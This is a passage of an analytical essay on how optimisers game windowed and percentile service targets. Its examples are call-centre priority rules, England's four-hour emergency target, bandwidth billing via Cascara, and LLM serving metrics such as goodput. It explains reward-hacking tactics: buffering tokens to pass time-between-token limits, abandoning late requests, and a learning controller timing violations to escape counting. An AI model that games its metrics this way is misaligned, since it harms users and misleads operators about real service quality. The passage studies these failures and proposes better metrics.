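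A rolling window also gives a controller less reason to stop preventing outages once the target has been missed. Suppose an hour-long outage exceeds the allowance, and the provider pays a penalty for each day the figure is below target. The figure recovers when the outage drops out of the window 30 days later. Until then, the service can fail for up to another 43.2 minutes without delaying the recovery, but any more downtime prolongs the breach. With a calendar window and a single monthly penalty, further outages that month add no penalty.

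To exploit a rolling window fully, a controller must track when each past violation will drop out, which takes much more information than the current count and the time, which are enough for a window that resets. This protection disappears if the provider pays only according to the rolling figure on invoice day, because the controller can then treat that day as the reset.

### Short windows and noise

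Shorter windows limit how many failures a controller can concentrate together, because each window allows fewer in total. In a sample of 70 American retail contracts that Hosseinifard and colleagues cite, 79% had review periods shorter than two weeks.

The disadvantage of short windows is that chance more often determines whether a service meets its target. If 0.5% of a service's requests are slow, independently of one another, the service misses a p99 target in about 9% of windows of 100 requests but almost never in windows of 10,000. *Service-Level Variability of Inbound Call Centers* reports that service levels measured over a day or less vary so much that a manager who plans staff for the expected level can't rely on reaching it. A provider then has to keep spare capacity or accept some penalties that are due to chance.

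Longer windows make it easier to hit the target exactly. In the simulation by Hosseinifard and colleagues, the adjusting supplier earned the lump-sum bonus in 71% of ten-period windows when storage was most expensive, and in 95% of 90-period windows. Its average service also rose from 81.5% to 89.6%, so a longer window can benefit the buyer too when the bonus is a lump sum.

### What a learning controller must observe

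An RL controller can learn these strategies only if it can tell when a violation matters a lot and when it matters little. It needs to observe the time and allowance left in the window, or something that reveals them. If it observes neither, it can at best learn how much a violation matters on average and apply that throughout the window, as in the previous section. With only a clock, it could learn to reduce capacity near the end of windows that usually finish with allowance to spare. With a running count of violations, it could learn to stop preventing them once the target can no longer be met.

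Some of this information can reach the controller indirectly. It can infer its position in a daily window from the time of day, and if it has memory, it can count violations itself. An engineer might also add the remaining error budget as an input, perhaps to make the controller more careful when little is left.

The controller must also link an action to a penalty that may come much later. RL programs often give less weight to distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a penalty one day away counts for less than a millionth of its full value. A monthly window also gives only 12 pass-or-fail results a year, compared with 144 a day for the ten-minute averages some power grids use, so learning from monthly results would probably require a simulator.

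### Controllers that spend the allowance by design

Control engineers have deliberately built controllers that track past violations. They use model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead with a model of the system, carries out the first step and then plans again. It is typically applied to heating and cooling buildings. Shi and Jones (2025) write in *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* that a European standard permits room temperatures outside the comfort range 5% of the time, so a controller that never uses this allowance may waste energy.

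In *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation*, Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues (2013) describe a controller that keeps a running average of violations. While the average is below the permitted level, the controller may loosen its constraint on the next step. When the average is above that level, the controller must keep the expected violation in the next step at or below a set limit, and the average then returns to the permitted level with probability one. The engineer can count violations or measure their size, and a separate cap limits the size of each one.

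Shi and Jones use a simpler rule, which works like a bank balance:

*c*(*t*) = *c*(*t* − 1) + η(α − *v*(*t*))

Here α is the permitted share of violations, *v*(*t*) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 5%, one violation lowers the balance by as much as 19 compliant steps raise it. When the balance runs low, the controller plans for the worst possible disturbance and allows no violations. This guarantees the long-run average even if the engineer does not know how likely each disturbance is, as long as disturbances stay within a known range.

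*Adaptive Relaxation based Non-Conservative Chance Constrained Stochastic MPC* (2024) goes further by loosening the constraint to encourage violations while the average is below the maximum. Under ideal control, the average provably converges to that maximum.

Since the count never restarts, these controllers have no deadline for using leftover allowance, and exceeding the limit makes them stricter. But a plain average lets unused allowance build up indefinitely. After a year without violations, a 5% rule would permit 19 consecutive days outside the comfort range. Korda and colleagues let the engineer give older steps exponentially less weight. With hourly steps and an average memory of 30 days, the same rule would permit at most about 37 hours in a row, and the cap on each violation would still limit how hot or cold the rooms could get.

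## What happened in call centres and hospitals?

In the experiment by Katok and colleagues, people exploited a target less than a perfect optimiser would. Firms and public bodies have long worked under such targets, with more at stake. Call centres promise to answer a set share of calls within a time limit, and English hospitals must deal with a set share of emergency patients within four hours.

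### Priority when it matters least

Many companies pay an outside call centre to handle their customers' calls, and the contract often sets a percentile target for delay, such as answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds. The same agents may also answer calls from customers without such a contract. Milner and Olsen (2008), in *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers*, describe a call centre that gave contract customers priority only in off-peak hours, when they needed it least. They prove that, under their approximation, this is rational when the contract sets a percentile target.

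That approximation is called heavy traffic, and it assumes that agents are almost always busy. If both groups' calls take equally long and nobody hangs up, the order in which agents answer then hardly changes how many people are waiting in total, so the call centre is dividing a roughly fixed amount of waiting between the two groups. It only has to meet the percentile for contract customers, and it has a reason to favour customers without a contract. Olsen explains in Washington University in St. Louis' *Some phone agreements have a catch* that good service may bring in more revenue from these customers or persuade them to sign contracts.

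Suppose each group of customers makes 30 calls a minute, so a group with *n* callers in the queue waits about 2*n* seconds. The day has five equal periods, and the contract requires 80% of contract calls to wait no more than 20 seconds, which corresponds to ten contract callers in the queue. In each period, the call centre can hold the number of contract callers in the queue at ten or let them fill the whole queue. The second option reduces other customers' waits most at the peak, and the contract allows it in one period out of five.

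| Period | Callers waiting | Wait if all are treated alike | Contract customers' wait | Other customers' wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 s | 20 s | 28 s |
| 2 | 28 | 28 s | 20 s | 36 s |
| 3 | 32 | 32 s | 20 s | 44 s |
| 4 | 36 | 36 s | 20 s | 52 s |
| 5 (peak) | 80 | 80 s | 160 s | 0 s |
| Average | 40 | 40 s | 48 s | 32 s |

The call centre meets its contract exactly, but contract customers wait longer on average than customers without a contract, and longer than they would if agents treated everyone alike. As Olsen warns, a contract can therefore leave customers worse off than having none. This requires a severe peak, and with fewer than 40 callers waiting in the fifth period, contract customers in this example would still gain on average.

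*A discussion of service level metrics* (2010), a post on a blog about call-centre mathematics, explains the case slightly differently. At the peak, the call centre cannot meet the limit even if it answers contract customers first, so giving them priority would be wasted, and it catches up when traffic is low. In the table, the call centre could meet the limit at the peak but finds it too expensive. In both cases, good results in quiet hours can offset bad ones at the peak because the contract counts them together.

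The evidence that this happens in practice comes from a single call centre, and the published summary of the case gives no figures for how long customers waited.

### Contracts that protect the peak

A fixed charge for each late call would not solve the problem. It would work like the price λ in the ten-level example, and the call centre would still let contract customers wait at the peak if the benefit to its other customers outweighed the charge.

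Milner and Olsen suggest contracts with a term for the second moment of delay, the average of the squared delay. Doubling a wait then makes it count four times as much. Suppose the call centre in the example minimises the other customers' wait plus one fortieth of the square of the contract customers' wait, both in seconds. It then does best by keeping contract customers' waits at 20 seconds in every period, including the peak. The other customers wait 140 seconds at the peak and 60 seconds on average. If the call centre squared both groups' waits and weighted them equally, everyone would wait equally long. Milner and Olsen compared contracts by the mean, variance and outer percentiles of delay for both groups, and argue that a second-moment term would benefit contract customers and be, in a sense, fairer.

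Another remedy is to measure shorter periods separately. Baron and Milner (2009), in *Staffing to Maximize Profit for Call Centers with Alternate Service-Level Agreements*, analyse contracts that measure service over a short period such as a rush hour. According to a research survey by Aksin, Armony and Mehrotra (2007), *The Modern Call Center*, this approach is meant to overcome the problem that Milner and Olsen found. In the example, the call centre could no longer neglect all contract callers during the peak, but it could still neglect a fifth of them in every period.

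### Callers who have passed the limit

The same targets give call centres a reason to neglect callers who have already waited longer than the limit, just as a latency limit gives a controller a reason to abandon a late request. Koole (2013) points out that a manager who wants to raise the share of calls answered in time can best do so by giving these callers the lowest priority, or by leaving them to wait until they hang up. Under this policy, an agent who becomes free takes the caller who has waited longest among those still within the limit.

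Suppose a fault leaves 60 callers in the queue, all of whom have already waited more than 20 seconds. Agents can answer ten calls a minute and nine new calls arrive each minute, so the backlog takes an hour to clear. If agents always take the longest-waiting caller, the original callers wait up to six more minutes, and the first new callers wait about six minutes. Only about 30 of the hour's 600 callers are answered within 20 seconds. If agents take new callers first, all 540 are answered within 20 seconds, which gives a score of 90%, but the last of the original 60 waits another hour. Excluding the time the original callers had already waited, the average wait is three minutes in both cases.

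So the rule helps 510 callers and harms 60, and some operators might openly accept that. But the metric doesn't limit how long the 60 wait. A call centre that also wanted to save on staff could answer only nine calls a minute, never answer the original callers and still report 90%. If it didn't count callers who hang up, it could report 100%.

Koole argues from the definition of the metric and gives no measurements. The *Manager's Guide to Call Center Service Levels* from Verint, which sells software to call centres, mentions "horror stories" of customers sent to the back of the queue, but names no company and gives no figures. Managers could follow this rule, but neither source shows how many do.

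Koole's own proposal is to measure the average excess, the number of seconds by which each wait exceeds the limit. *A discussion of service level metrics* compares waits of 0, 10, 30 and 100 seconds with waits of 0, 10, 24 and 30 seconds. With a 20-second limit, both sets score 50%, but the average excess is 22.5 seconds in the first and 3.5 in the second. Late callers continue to add to this figure, so it gives agents a reason to answer them. (Percentage targets leave open which callers wait and for how long, and Soh and Gurvich take up such ambiguity in *What's in a Constraint?*.)

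### The rush before four hours

Hospitals provide much better data. Under England's four-hour target, an emergency department must admit, discharge or transfer a set share of its patients within four hours of arrival. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) gives the share as 98% from December 2004 and 95% from November 2010. Managers who consistently missed the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed it in a given week also paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed too long, roughly twice what it received for an average emergency patient. A hospital with 1,000 patients in a week therefore paid nothing if 50 of them stayed too long, but about $15,300 if 51 did.

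Hospitals reorganised to meet the limit. They installed systems that track how long each patient has been there and alert doctors as the limit approaches, for instance by changing the colour of the screen after three hours. Most departments also employed staff to monitor these times.

Researchers have studied the distribution of lengths of stay since the early months of the 98% rule, when Locker and Mason (2005) published *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments*. In 15 hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, the share of patients who left during the last 20 minutes before the limit rose from 4.7% in 2003 to 8.4% in 2006. Among elderly patients, it rose from 7.4% to 17.3%. Hospitals were already under pressure in 2003, since the government had introduced an easier 90% version of the target in 2002 (*Innovations to reduce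 demand and crowding in emergency care*).

Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* shows that the national figures for 2007–08 also have a large spike close to four hours, but hospitals differed widely. Some treated most patients quickly and had no rush at the end, while others rushed a substantial share through in the last ten minutes.

A spike can arise because staff speed up care for patients who would otherwise stay too long, as the government wanted. It can also arise because staff let other patients stay until the deadline approaches, or record a false time. In the 15 trusts, the share of patients who left within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3% between 2003 and 2006, but the average stay grew by about 9 minutes, and by 30 minutes for patients admitted to a ward. Hospitals may therefore have cut the longest stays while others lengthened, though a comparison over time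 cannot separate the target's effect from the effects of other changes in those years.

Falsely recorded times probably explain little of the spike. Gruber and colleagues looked at the last digits of recorded stays, which should be evenly spread if nobody alters them, and estimated that staff had misrecorded fewer than 1% of cases. They also note that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. If altering records had been easy, those hospitals could have avoided their fines.

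### Did the target help patients?

Gruber and colleagues studied how the target affected patients, using 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments from April 2011 to March 2013. They had no national data from before the target and no exempt hospitals for comparison, so they used bunching, a method economists developed to study how people respond to tax thresholds. They counted the stays in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to those shorter than three hours or longer than 400 minutes. They then used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left in each interval in between without the target. More patients left just before four hours than the curve predicted, and fewer left afterwards. The researchers used this difference to calculate how many patients left earlier because of the target.

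The patients who left before four hours because of the target were different from those who would have done so anyway. To estimate the target's effect on treatment and deaths, the researchers therefore calculated what outcomes this mixture of patients would have had without the target and compared them with the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
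| Stay, all patients in the affected range | 21 minutes shorter | −8% |
| Stay, patients moved to before four hours | 59 minutes shorter | |
| Chance of admission to a ward | up 4.6 percentage points | +12% |
| Tests in the emergency department | 0.1 more per patient | +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | down 0.4 percentage points | −14% |
| Deaths within a year | | −3% |

(The version published in 2023 gives the same estimates for the stay and for deaths.)

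Hospitals seem to have made some of the extra admissions to end patients' measured waits. These admissions brought no significant increase in time spent on wards or in the number of procedures, and Gruber and colleagues describe them as placeholders. They still raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Even so, the cost per year of life saved was about $43,000, cautiously assuming that the reduction in deaths lasted only one year.

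Two comparisons suggest that the shorter stays, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives. Across 36 diagnosis groups, stays shortened most and deaths fell most for the most dangerous conditions, but the target raised admissions no more for these than for other conditions. When wards were full, the target led to fewer extra admissions than at other times, but deaths fell by about the same amount.

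The target also made doctors shift their effort towards patients about to pass the limit. When many patients were close to four hours, new arrivals waited longer if their predicted stay was more than three hours, but not if it was shorter. This resembles the call-centre rule of helping those about to become late, but here it coincided with better results for patients overall.

### What the hospital estimates leave out

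The method assumes that the target did not affect stays of less than three hours. Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that if hospitals delayed some of those patients to concentrate on others, the true reduction in waiting is smaller than the estimate, but their tests found no sign of such delays. The estimate also holds staffing and computer systems fixed, so it doesn't contradict the longer average stays in the 15 trusts, which reflect all the changes of those years.

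The method also assumes that the target did not affect the health of patients who stayed much longer than four hours, which is a more serious limitation for the question of hidden violations. This assumption excludes the neglect that Koole's argument predicts for patients who have already passed the limit. If such neglect did occur and raised their death rate, the method would overestimate the target's benefit, because it uses that death rate to predict what would have happened to the patients whom the target moved forward.

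HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports on a study of more than 5 million patients in England from 2016 to 2018. The study found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival.

English hospitals have not met the 95% target nationally since July 2015, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* From 2011–12 to 2015–16, an average of 1.1 million patients a year stayed longer than four hours, about 400,000 more than the target allowed. A review in 2019 proposed several replacements, including the mean waiting time, which would count every extra minute. Black (2022) opposed NHS England's plan to abolish the target in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, arguing that waits much longer than four hours increase deaths. The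 target survived, but with lower interim goals of 76% for March 2024 and 78% for March 2025. The 78% goal allows up to 22% of patients to stay longer than four hours, with no limit on how long.

### From staff to software

The call centre in Milner and Olsen's model resembles a controller more closely than a hospital does, because it values contract customers' time only as far as the contract requires. Gruber and colleagues expect hospitals to care about deaths as well as the target, which limits how far they would sacrifice one patient to get another out in time. In busy periods, patients of all kinds stayed longer, but the order of priority between severe and mild cases hardly changed. The patients whom doctors moved forward also had slightly worse medical histories than those who stayed beyond four hours. A controller rewarded only for the share of requests within a time limit would have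 no such constraint, so the mild distortions in hospitals are weak evidence that distortions from software would also be mild.

In other respects, people have more ways to exploit a target than a controller does. A controller can only use the actions its designers gave it, while staff know the rule and can invent new responses to it, such as moving a patient to a ward before the diagnosis is complete.

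The four-hour target benefited patients because faster treatment was good for them, whatever the motive for it. A controller that brings most requests under a useful limit would likewise help the users who made those requests, even if it did nothing for the rest.

Hospitals also had few opportunities to choose which patients to neglect. In a typical hour, a department had only three or four patients approaching the limit and about as many doctors on duty. A program that schedules thousands of requests a second has far more requests to choose from.

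## How do network and language-model serving systems use what is not counted?

Cloud companies pay for internet traffic under contracts that bill by the 95th percentile of usage, ignoring the busiest 5% of the month. They run programs that move as much traffic as possible into that 5%. A program that serves a language model can improve its score by holding back finished text or by abandoning requests that are already late.

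### Thirty-six free hours a month

Internet providers usually charge cloud companies for the 95th percentile of their bandwidth use. Zenlayer, which sells bandwidth, describes the calculation in its public terms, *Burstable 95th*. It records use about every five minutes, separately for incoming and outgoing traffic. At the end of the month it sorts the samples for each direction, discards the top 5% and takes the highest one left. The customer pays for the larger of the two results.

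A 30-day month has 8,640 five-minute samples, so the top 5%, or 432 samples (36 hours), are free. A customer who sends 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) for 36 hours and 1 Gbps for the rest of the month pays for 1 Gbps. If the customer sends 10 Gbps for one more sample, they pay for 10 Gbps.

Users decide when traffic arrives, so a customer with a single link has little control over its peaks, but one with several links can choose which link carries them. Singh (2021), in *Traffic Engineering in Planet-Scale Cloud Networks*, gives an example with two equally priced links and three periods. For simplicity, the provider in the example charges for the median, so one of the three periods is free on each link.

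| Period | Total traffic | Even split, per link | Better plan, link A | Better plan, link B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Billed (median) | | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Both plans carry the same traffic, but the even split costs 3 units for the two links together and the better plan costs 2. The saving grows with the number of links. By switching between them, a company with 20 links could in principle have one running at full capacity at every moment of the month, and none of those bursts would count.

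### How Cascara fills the free intervals

Cascara is a traffic controller that Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effective Cloud Edge Traffic Engineering with Cascara*, tested on data from a large cloud provider. The provider exchanges traffic with more than 7,000 other networks, but links to three internet providers account for most of its North American bandwidth bill. Let *x*(*i*, *j*) be the traffic on link *i* in interval *j*, *c*(*i*) the link's price and *z*(*i*) its billed bandwidth. The task is to

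minimise Σ *c*(*i*) *z*(*i*) subject to *z*(*i*) ≥ *x*(*i*, *j*) − *M*δ(*i*, *j*),

while carrying all traffic and keeping every link within its capacity. The variable δ is 1 if the interval is free on that link and 0 if it counts, and at most 5% of a link's intervals may be free. *M* is a very large number, so traffic in a free interval cannot raise *z*. As in the ten-level example, the optimiser pays for whether an interval counts as an exception, and the size of the exception costs nothing.

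Singh first solved the problem with full knowledge of each month's traffic. Over 12 months, the best plans cut the combined bill for the three providers by 65% on average. On one link, the plan lowered the billed level to about 15% of capacity and ran the link almost full in the free intervals. The saving was still about 40% when every link had the same price, so most of it did not depend on cheaper links.

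In operation, future traffic is unknown, so Cascara fixes a total billed bandwidth at the start of the month, normally the level that proved right for the previous month, and fills the cheapest links first. When traffic exceeds the total, it runs one or more links close to capacity, using up some of their free intervals. It uses small links before large ones, to keep the large ones for bigger peaks. If the free intervals run out, it has to raise the billed level for the whole month, which wastes the free intervals already used. In tests on a year of traffic, this method cut the bill by 55%. Pretium, an older system, minimises the average of each link's busiest 10% of intervals, which does count the peaks, and cut the same bill by only 11%.

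These savings assume that any link can carry any traffic, but a link may have no route to a given user, or only a slow one. Singh and colleagues therefore limited the choice to links at the same site with a suitable route, and compared their latency using more than 300 million measurements. The difference was under 3 ms about 80% of the time. With this restriction, Cascara saved 11–50% per site and 21% overall, and they give 3 ms as the upper bound on the added latency. But the comparison uses median latency over 15-minute periods, so the increase could be larger for the slowest requests.

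### Uncertain demand

A plan that uses every free interval leaves no room for error. *Oceanus* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese content delivery network, which stores videos and web pages close to users at more than 2,300 sites. At one site, unplanned traffic in 0.1% of intervals, or about 45 minutes a month, raised the billed level from 10% to 72% of capacity. The site had already planned to use all of the 5% of intervals that were free, so the extra intervals counted and the billed level rose to that of the burst.

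Lin and colleagues identify three causes of such errors. Monthly traffic differs from the forecast, and their data included the Paris Olympics. The program that assigns requests to sites sometimes overrides the plan to meet latency limits. Traffic also changes between a decision and its execution.

The Oceanus system recalculates the billed level every day and spreads the remaining free intervals over the rest of the month. When it needs a burst, it picks the site whose bill would rise least. In a simulation with recorded traffic, Oceanus reduced costs by 21.4%, compared with 8.1% for Cascara. Elsewhere the paper gives Cascara's saving as 21.6%, so the size of the advantage is unclear. When the controllers were given the current demand and could carry out their plans exactly, Cascara achieved 86% of the possible saving and Oceanus 93%. Under realistic conditions, the figures fell to 51.5%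 for Cascara and 79.4% for Oceanus.

Oceanus also shows that a percentile rule applied to each site can greatly understate how often the whole network exceeds what it pays for. Each site is supposed to exceed its billed level no more than 5% of the time. But the sites' combined billed level was only the 47th percentile of the network's total traffic, so the network exceeded it more than half the time.

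### Is this gaming if the contract allows it?

The seller publishes the rule, so nobody is deceived, and Zenlayer advertises it as protection against charges for temporary spikes. Singh argues that the agreed price already reflects what the connection is worth to both sides, so a customer may reasonably use a link up to its capacity. Cascara also makes the traffic on each link steadier and more predictable, which helps the provider plan.

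Still, the rule was meant to leave occasional spikes unbilled, and its designers probably did not expect a customer to produce them on purpose, for 36 hours a month on every link. The provider must build each link to carry the full burst, while the customer may pay for 15% of it. Singh acknowledges that the savings may come partly out of internet providers' profits and that networks that now exchange traffic for free might start charging for it. The tests therefore covered only paid links, and Singh suggests that the industry should reconsider how it prices bandwidth.

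This counts as reward hacking if the price is supposed to charge customers for the capacity they make a provider build, because Cascara defeats that purpose. If the price is simply the outcome of a bargain, Cascara is only making good use of the agreed terms. In either case the provider can change the contract, and the traffic in the free intervals arrived successfully. Oceanus even lets the bill rise when keeping it down would break a latency limit. Users of a language model are in a weaker position because they normally don't know which score the operator is trying to improve, and that score may leave out their own requests.

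### How operators score language-model services

A language model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Operators measure the *time to first token* (TTFT), the wait before the answer begins, and the *time between tokens* (TBT). Some use the average time per output token (TPOT) instead of the individual gaps between tokens.

*Goodput* combines these limits with the amount of work done by measuring the output per second of requests that met their SLO. Many researchers count requests, some count tokens, and *Ascendra* (2025) reports goodput as a percentage of requests, so results from different papers are often not comparable.

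Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, point out two ways to improve these scores at users' expense. (They are not the team behind Autothrottle.)

### Holding back finished tokens

Suppose the limit is 150 ms between tokens. A server sends ten tokens 20 ms apart, then breaks the limit by pausing for a second to process another user's prompt before sending the eleventh. If the operator adds a buffer that releases one token every 150 ms, every gap meets the limit. But the user now receives the eleventh token 1,500 ms after the first instead of 1,180 ms, and no token arrives earlier than before.

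This works because the deadline for each token depends on when the previous one arrived:

*d*(*i*) = *t*(*i* − 1) + limit

Sending a token early brings the next deadline forward, so the metric penalises speed. Wang and colleagues tried such a buffer with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The gaps between tokens became almost constant, but the time users spent waiting for something to read did not fall. Throughput and the time to first token stayed the same. The test was a demonstration, and the paper names no provider that does this.

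A limit on the average gap has the opposite weakness, because a provider can hold tokens back and release them all at once (*PolyServe*, 2025). In the example, the server could send the first token and deliver the other ten together after 1,180 ms. The average gap would still be 118 ms, but the user would see only one token for more than a second.

### Why a late request is worth zero

Wang and colleagues write goodput as

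Goodput = (1/*T*) Σ **1**(*t*(*i*) ≤ *d*(*i*) for every token *i*) × *n*(*r*),

where the sum covers all requests *r* in a period of length *T*, and *n*(*r*) is the number of tokens in the answer. The term **1**(…) equals 1 if every token met its deadline and 0 otherwise. One late token therefore sets the value of the whole answer to zero, and nothing the server does afterwards can restore it.

Like the controller with a 200 ms limit, a scheduler that maximises goodput will therefore abandon late requests whenever it has other work, even requests that need only one more token. Wang and colleagues call this behaviour unacceptable for users. They derive it from the formula and do not measure how often it occurs in real systems.

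### Per-token deadlines and smooth goodput

Wang and colleagues propose to set deadlines by the user's reading speed:

*d*(*i*) = *V* × *i*

Here *V* is the time a user needs to read one token. The paper calls it a speed, but the formula only works if it is a time. Since the deadline no longer depends on the previous token, sending tokens early builds a reserve that the user can read during a pause.

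In the example with the one-second pause, suppose the user reads ten tokens per second and the clock starts at the first token. The eleventh token is due after 1,100 ms. It is 80 ms late without the buffer and 400 ms late with it, so holding tokens back now makes the score worse.

The second change replaces the all-or-nothing value of a request. Wang and colleagues define a user's idle time *l*(*r*) as the largest delay of any token behind its deadline, and then calculate

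benefit(*r*) = *n*(*r*) − α × *f*(*l*(*r*))

Smooth goodput is the total benefit per second. The function *f* turns idle time into a penalty, and α sets the penalty's weight. The metric uses the largest delay because a user who has already waited two seconds is reading two seconds behind schedule, and does not have to wait again if later tokens are up to two seconds late.

An answer that is slightly late now keeps most of its value. If *f* is the delay in seconds and α is 5, the weight used in the paper's tests, a 200-token answer that is 10 seconds late scores 150. After the delay, each further token adds to the score as long as it doesn't increase the delay, so the server gains by finishing the answer.

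But this formula can still favour dropping very late requests. With the same values, a 200-token answer that starts 60 seconds late has a benefit of −100, while a request dropped before its first token contributes zero. The benefit turns negative sooner for shorter answers, after 10 seconds for one of 50 tokens. An operator could prevent this by also applying a penalty for the time that users of dropped requests spent waiting.

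### What the re-evaluation found

Wang and colleagues set out to compare serving systems under the new metric, but their experiments cover only vLLM, with and without chunked prefill. They ran a model with 7 billion parameters on a single graphics processor and raised the load to nine requests per second, far more than it could handle. Throughput rose with load and then levelled off. Smooth goodput also rose at first, but fell once requests had to queue, because users waited a long time for the first token.

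Chunked prefill splits a long prompt into pieces so the server can keep generating tokens for other users between them, which made the gaps between tokens much more even. But Wang and colleagues found that users would not have noticed many of the pauses it removed, since they still had text to read. The experiments did not include a scheduler that abandons late requests, so they can't show how much smooth goodput would change that behaviour.

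### What newer systems do about late requests

Later work has adopted deadlines for each token. PolyServe uses them, and *Tropical* (2026) makes the same argument with the example of a server that delivers 20 tokens quickly and then pauses for a second. The practice of giving late requests no credit has been harder to change. *SLO-Guard* (2026), which searches for good server settings, follows it, although it also requires the chosen settings to meet p99 limits. *Beyond Greedy Chunking* (2026) criticises a rival scheduler because it may keep using capacity on requests that are already late and so block new ones.

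Some newer measurements fill part of the gap. *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026) also counts late requests as zero in its goodput figure, but it calculates a separate cost per 1,000 tokens that includes their output. It rejects any test in which delays keep growing or more than 1% of requests fail, so a system could not pass by abandoning much of its work.

Several schedulers postpone late requests instead of dropping them. *Niyama* (Goel, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) moves a request to a separate queue if it has missed its deadline or is about to, and serves that queue when load falls. At a load well above capacity, a scheduler that always took the earliest deadline first missed every deadline. Niyama's more flexible handling of prompts reduced the share of missed deadlines to 74%. Adding the separate queue reduced it to 26%, and also giving some preference to short requests reduced it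 to 16%.

In another test, the load switched between low and high every 15 minutes for four hours. Niyama missed 9% of deadlines, compared with more than 80% for two simpler schedulers. Postponing a few requests protected the rest. However, a count of missed deadlines does not measure how long the late requests waited, and this test had regular quiet periods in which the server could catch up.

Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, also promise never to drop a late request. Their system serves late requests after all others, starting with the least late. As in Koole's call centre, the user furthest past the limit comes last, so despite the promise, that user may not be served until load falls.

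Long prompts are the most likely to miss their deadlines, because one of them takes as much capacity as many short ones. Adnan and colleagues describe a backlog of 10 long requests that need 6 seconds each and 60 short ones that need 0.1 seconds each, all due within 9 seconds. Running the long requests first completes only one request on time, while running the short ones first completes 60. In a simulation with a large model, a policy that favoured short prompts raised the share of them that met their deadlines from 63% to 83%, but lowered the share for prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens from 34% to 16%.

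To expose this, Adnan and colleagues sort requests into six groups by prompt length and calculate a fairness index from the share of each group that was on time. The index is 1 if all groups do equally well. If the longest 1% of requests are all late and the rest are on time, the overall score is 99%, but the index drops to 0.83. The index still does not measure how late those requests were.

### When does dropping work help users?

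Suppose a service can answer 100 requests per second, and 120 arrive every second for ten minutes. Users leave after 10 seconds, but the service keeps working on their requests. If it answers in order of arrival, the queue grows by 20 requests per second. Everyone who arrives after the first 50 seconds leaves before their answer is ready, so only 6,000 of 72,000 users are served. If the service instead rejects one request in six on arrival, 60,000 users get an answer.

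Dropping requests that would miss their time limit, which engineers call load shedding, shortens the queue for all others. *PARD* (2026) argues for it in applications where a late result is useless. The paper recommends dropping them early, because a system that waits until failure is certain has already lost time on those requests.

The calculation changes if users are willing to wait, perhaps an hour for a summary of a long report. A queue would then serve all 72,000 once load fell, while load shedding would leave 12,000 with nothing. Goodput with a 10-second limit is the same in both cases, because it does not depend on what a late answer is worth. For this kind of work, *Cap-and-Track* (2026) limits how much enters the system at once and stores the rest until there is room.

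Dropping work also achieves little if the remaining load is still far too high. *DART-Q* (2026) tested this with a program that corrects errors in quantum computers under strict deadlines. With a longer queue, the share of dropped tasks fell from 36% to zero, but the share of missed deadlines rose only from 95.9% to 97.6%. The queue limit mainly determined whether tasks failed early or late. Failing early can still be better for users who can send their work elsewhere.

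Which requests are rejected or postponed depends on the rule for choosing them. In *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026), the standard policy rejected mostly the very longest requests and never the short ones. A milder policy treated all sizes alike and postponed requests instead of rejecting them, but useful goodput collapsed because the overload moved into the queue. A harsher policy had higher goodput and a lower p95 latency, but rejected more requests of every size except the shortest. An operator who looked only at goodput and p95 would prefer the harsher policy without seeing those rejections.

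Some designs make such choices visible. *Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) proposes rejecting or redirecting new requests when the server is close to its limit. The server may also miss one request's deadline by a limited amount to let through a prompt that has waited too long, and it records the miss as an exception to the SLO.

A rejected request may also be sent again. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied vLLM after a short overload, when client programs automatically retried calls that had timed out. Stopping work on abandoned calls did not restore service on its own in any test with retries. Only 12–38% of the calls that arrived after the overload received an answer. Most of the retries that vLLM ran had started less than half a second before they timed out again, and 79–85% of the prompt tokens it processed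 were for work it later cancelled.

Limiting retries restored service, but many calls from the overload never received an answer. Zhang and Wang also tried merging repeated calls so that the server did the work only once. Every call from the overload onward then received an answer, though some were late, unless the server had already cancelled the work that the call was waiting for. Goodput would not count the late answers, just as it would not count the calls left unanswered under the retry limit.

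## Have learning controllers moved violations out of sight?

Cascara fills the free traffic intervals because engineers designed it to. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (RL) would have to discover such a strategy itself. Power grids are a good place to look for this, because American grids have worked under windowed standards since 1997 and researchers have trained controllers to meet them. Autoscalers, which are programs that decide how many servers an application needs, are another good place to look, because their reward often includes a service-level objective (SLO).

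### How a grid measures imbalance

American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use, and falls when they produce less. Each large grid consists of regions, and each region's operator has to balance its supply and demand. A program called automatic generation control does most of this balancing by adjusting the output of power stations every few seconds.

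*Area control error* (ACE) is a region's power imbalance in megawatts (MW). It is the power the region exports minus the power it agreed to export, adjusted for the help regions owe one another when the frequency is off target. A positive ACE means the region is producing too much.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for ACE. The first, Control Performance Standard 1 (CPS1), is a yearly average. NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* calculates a factor for each minute, which in simplified form is

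*f* = [ACE/(−10*B*)] × Δ*F*/ε²

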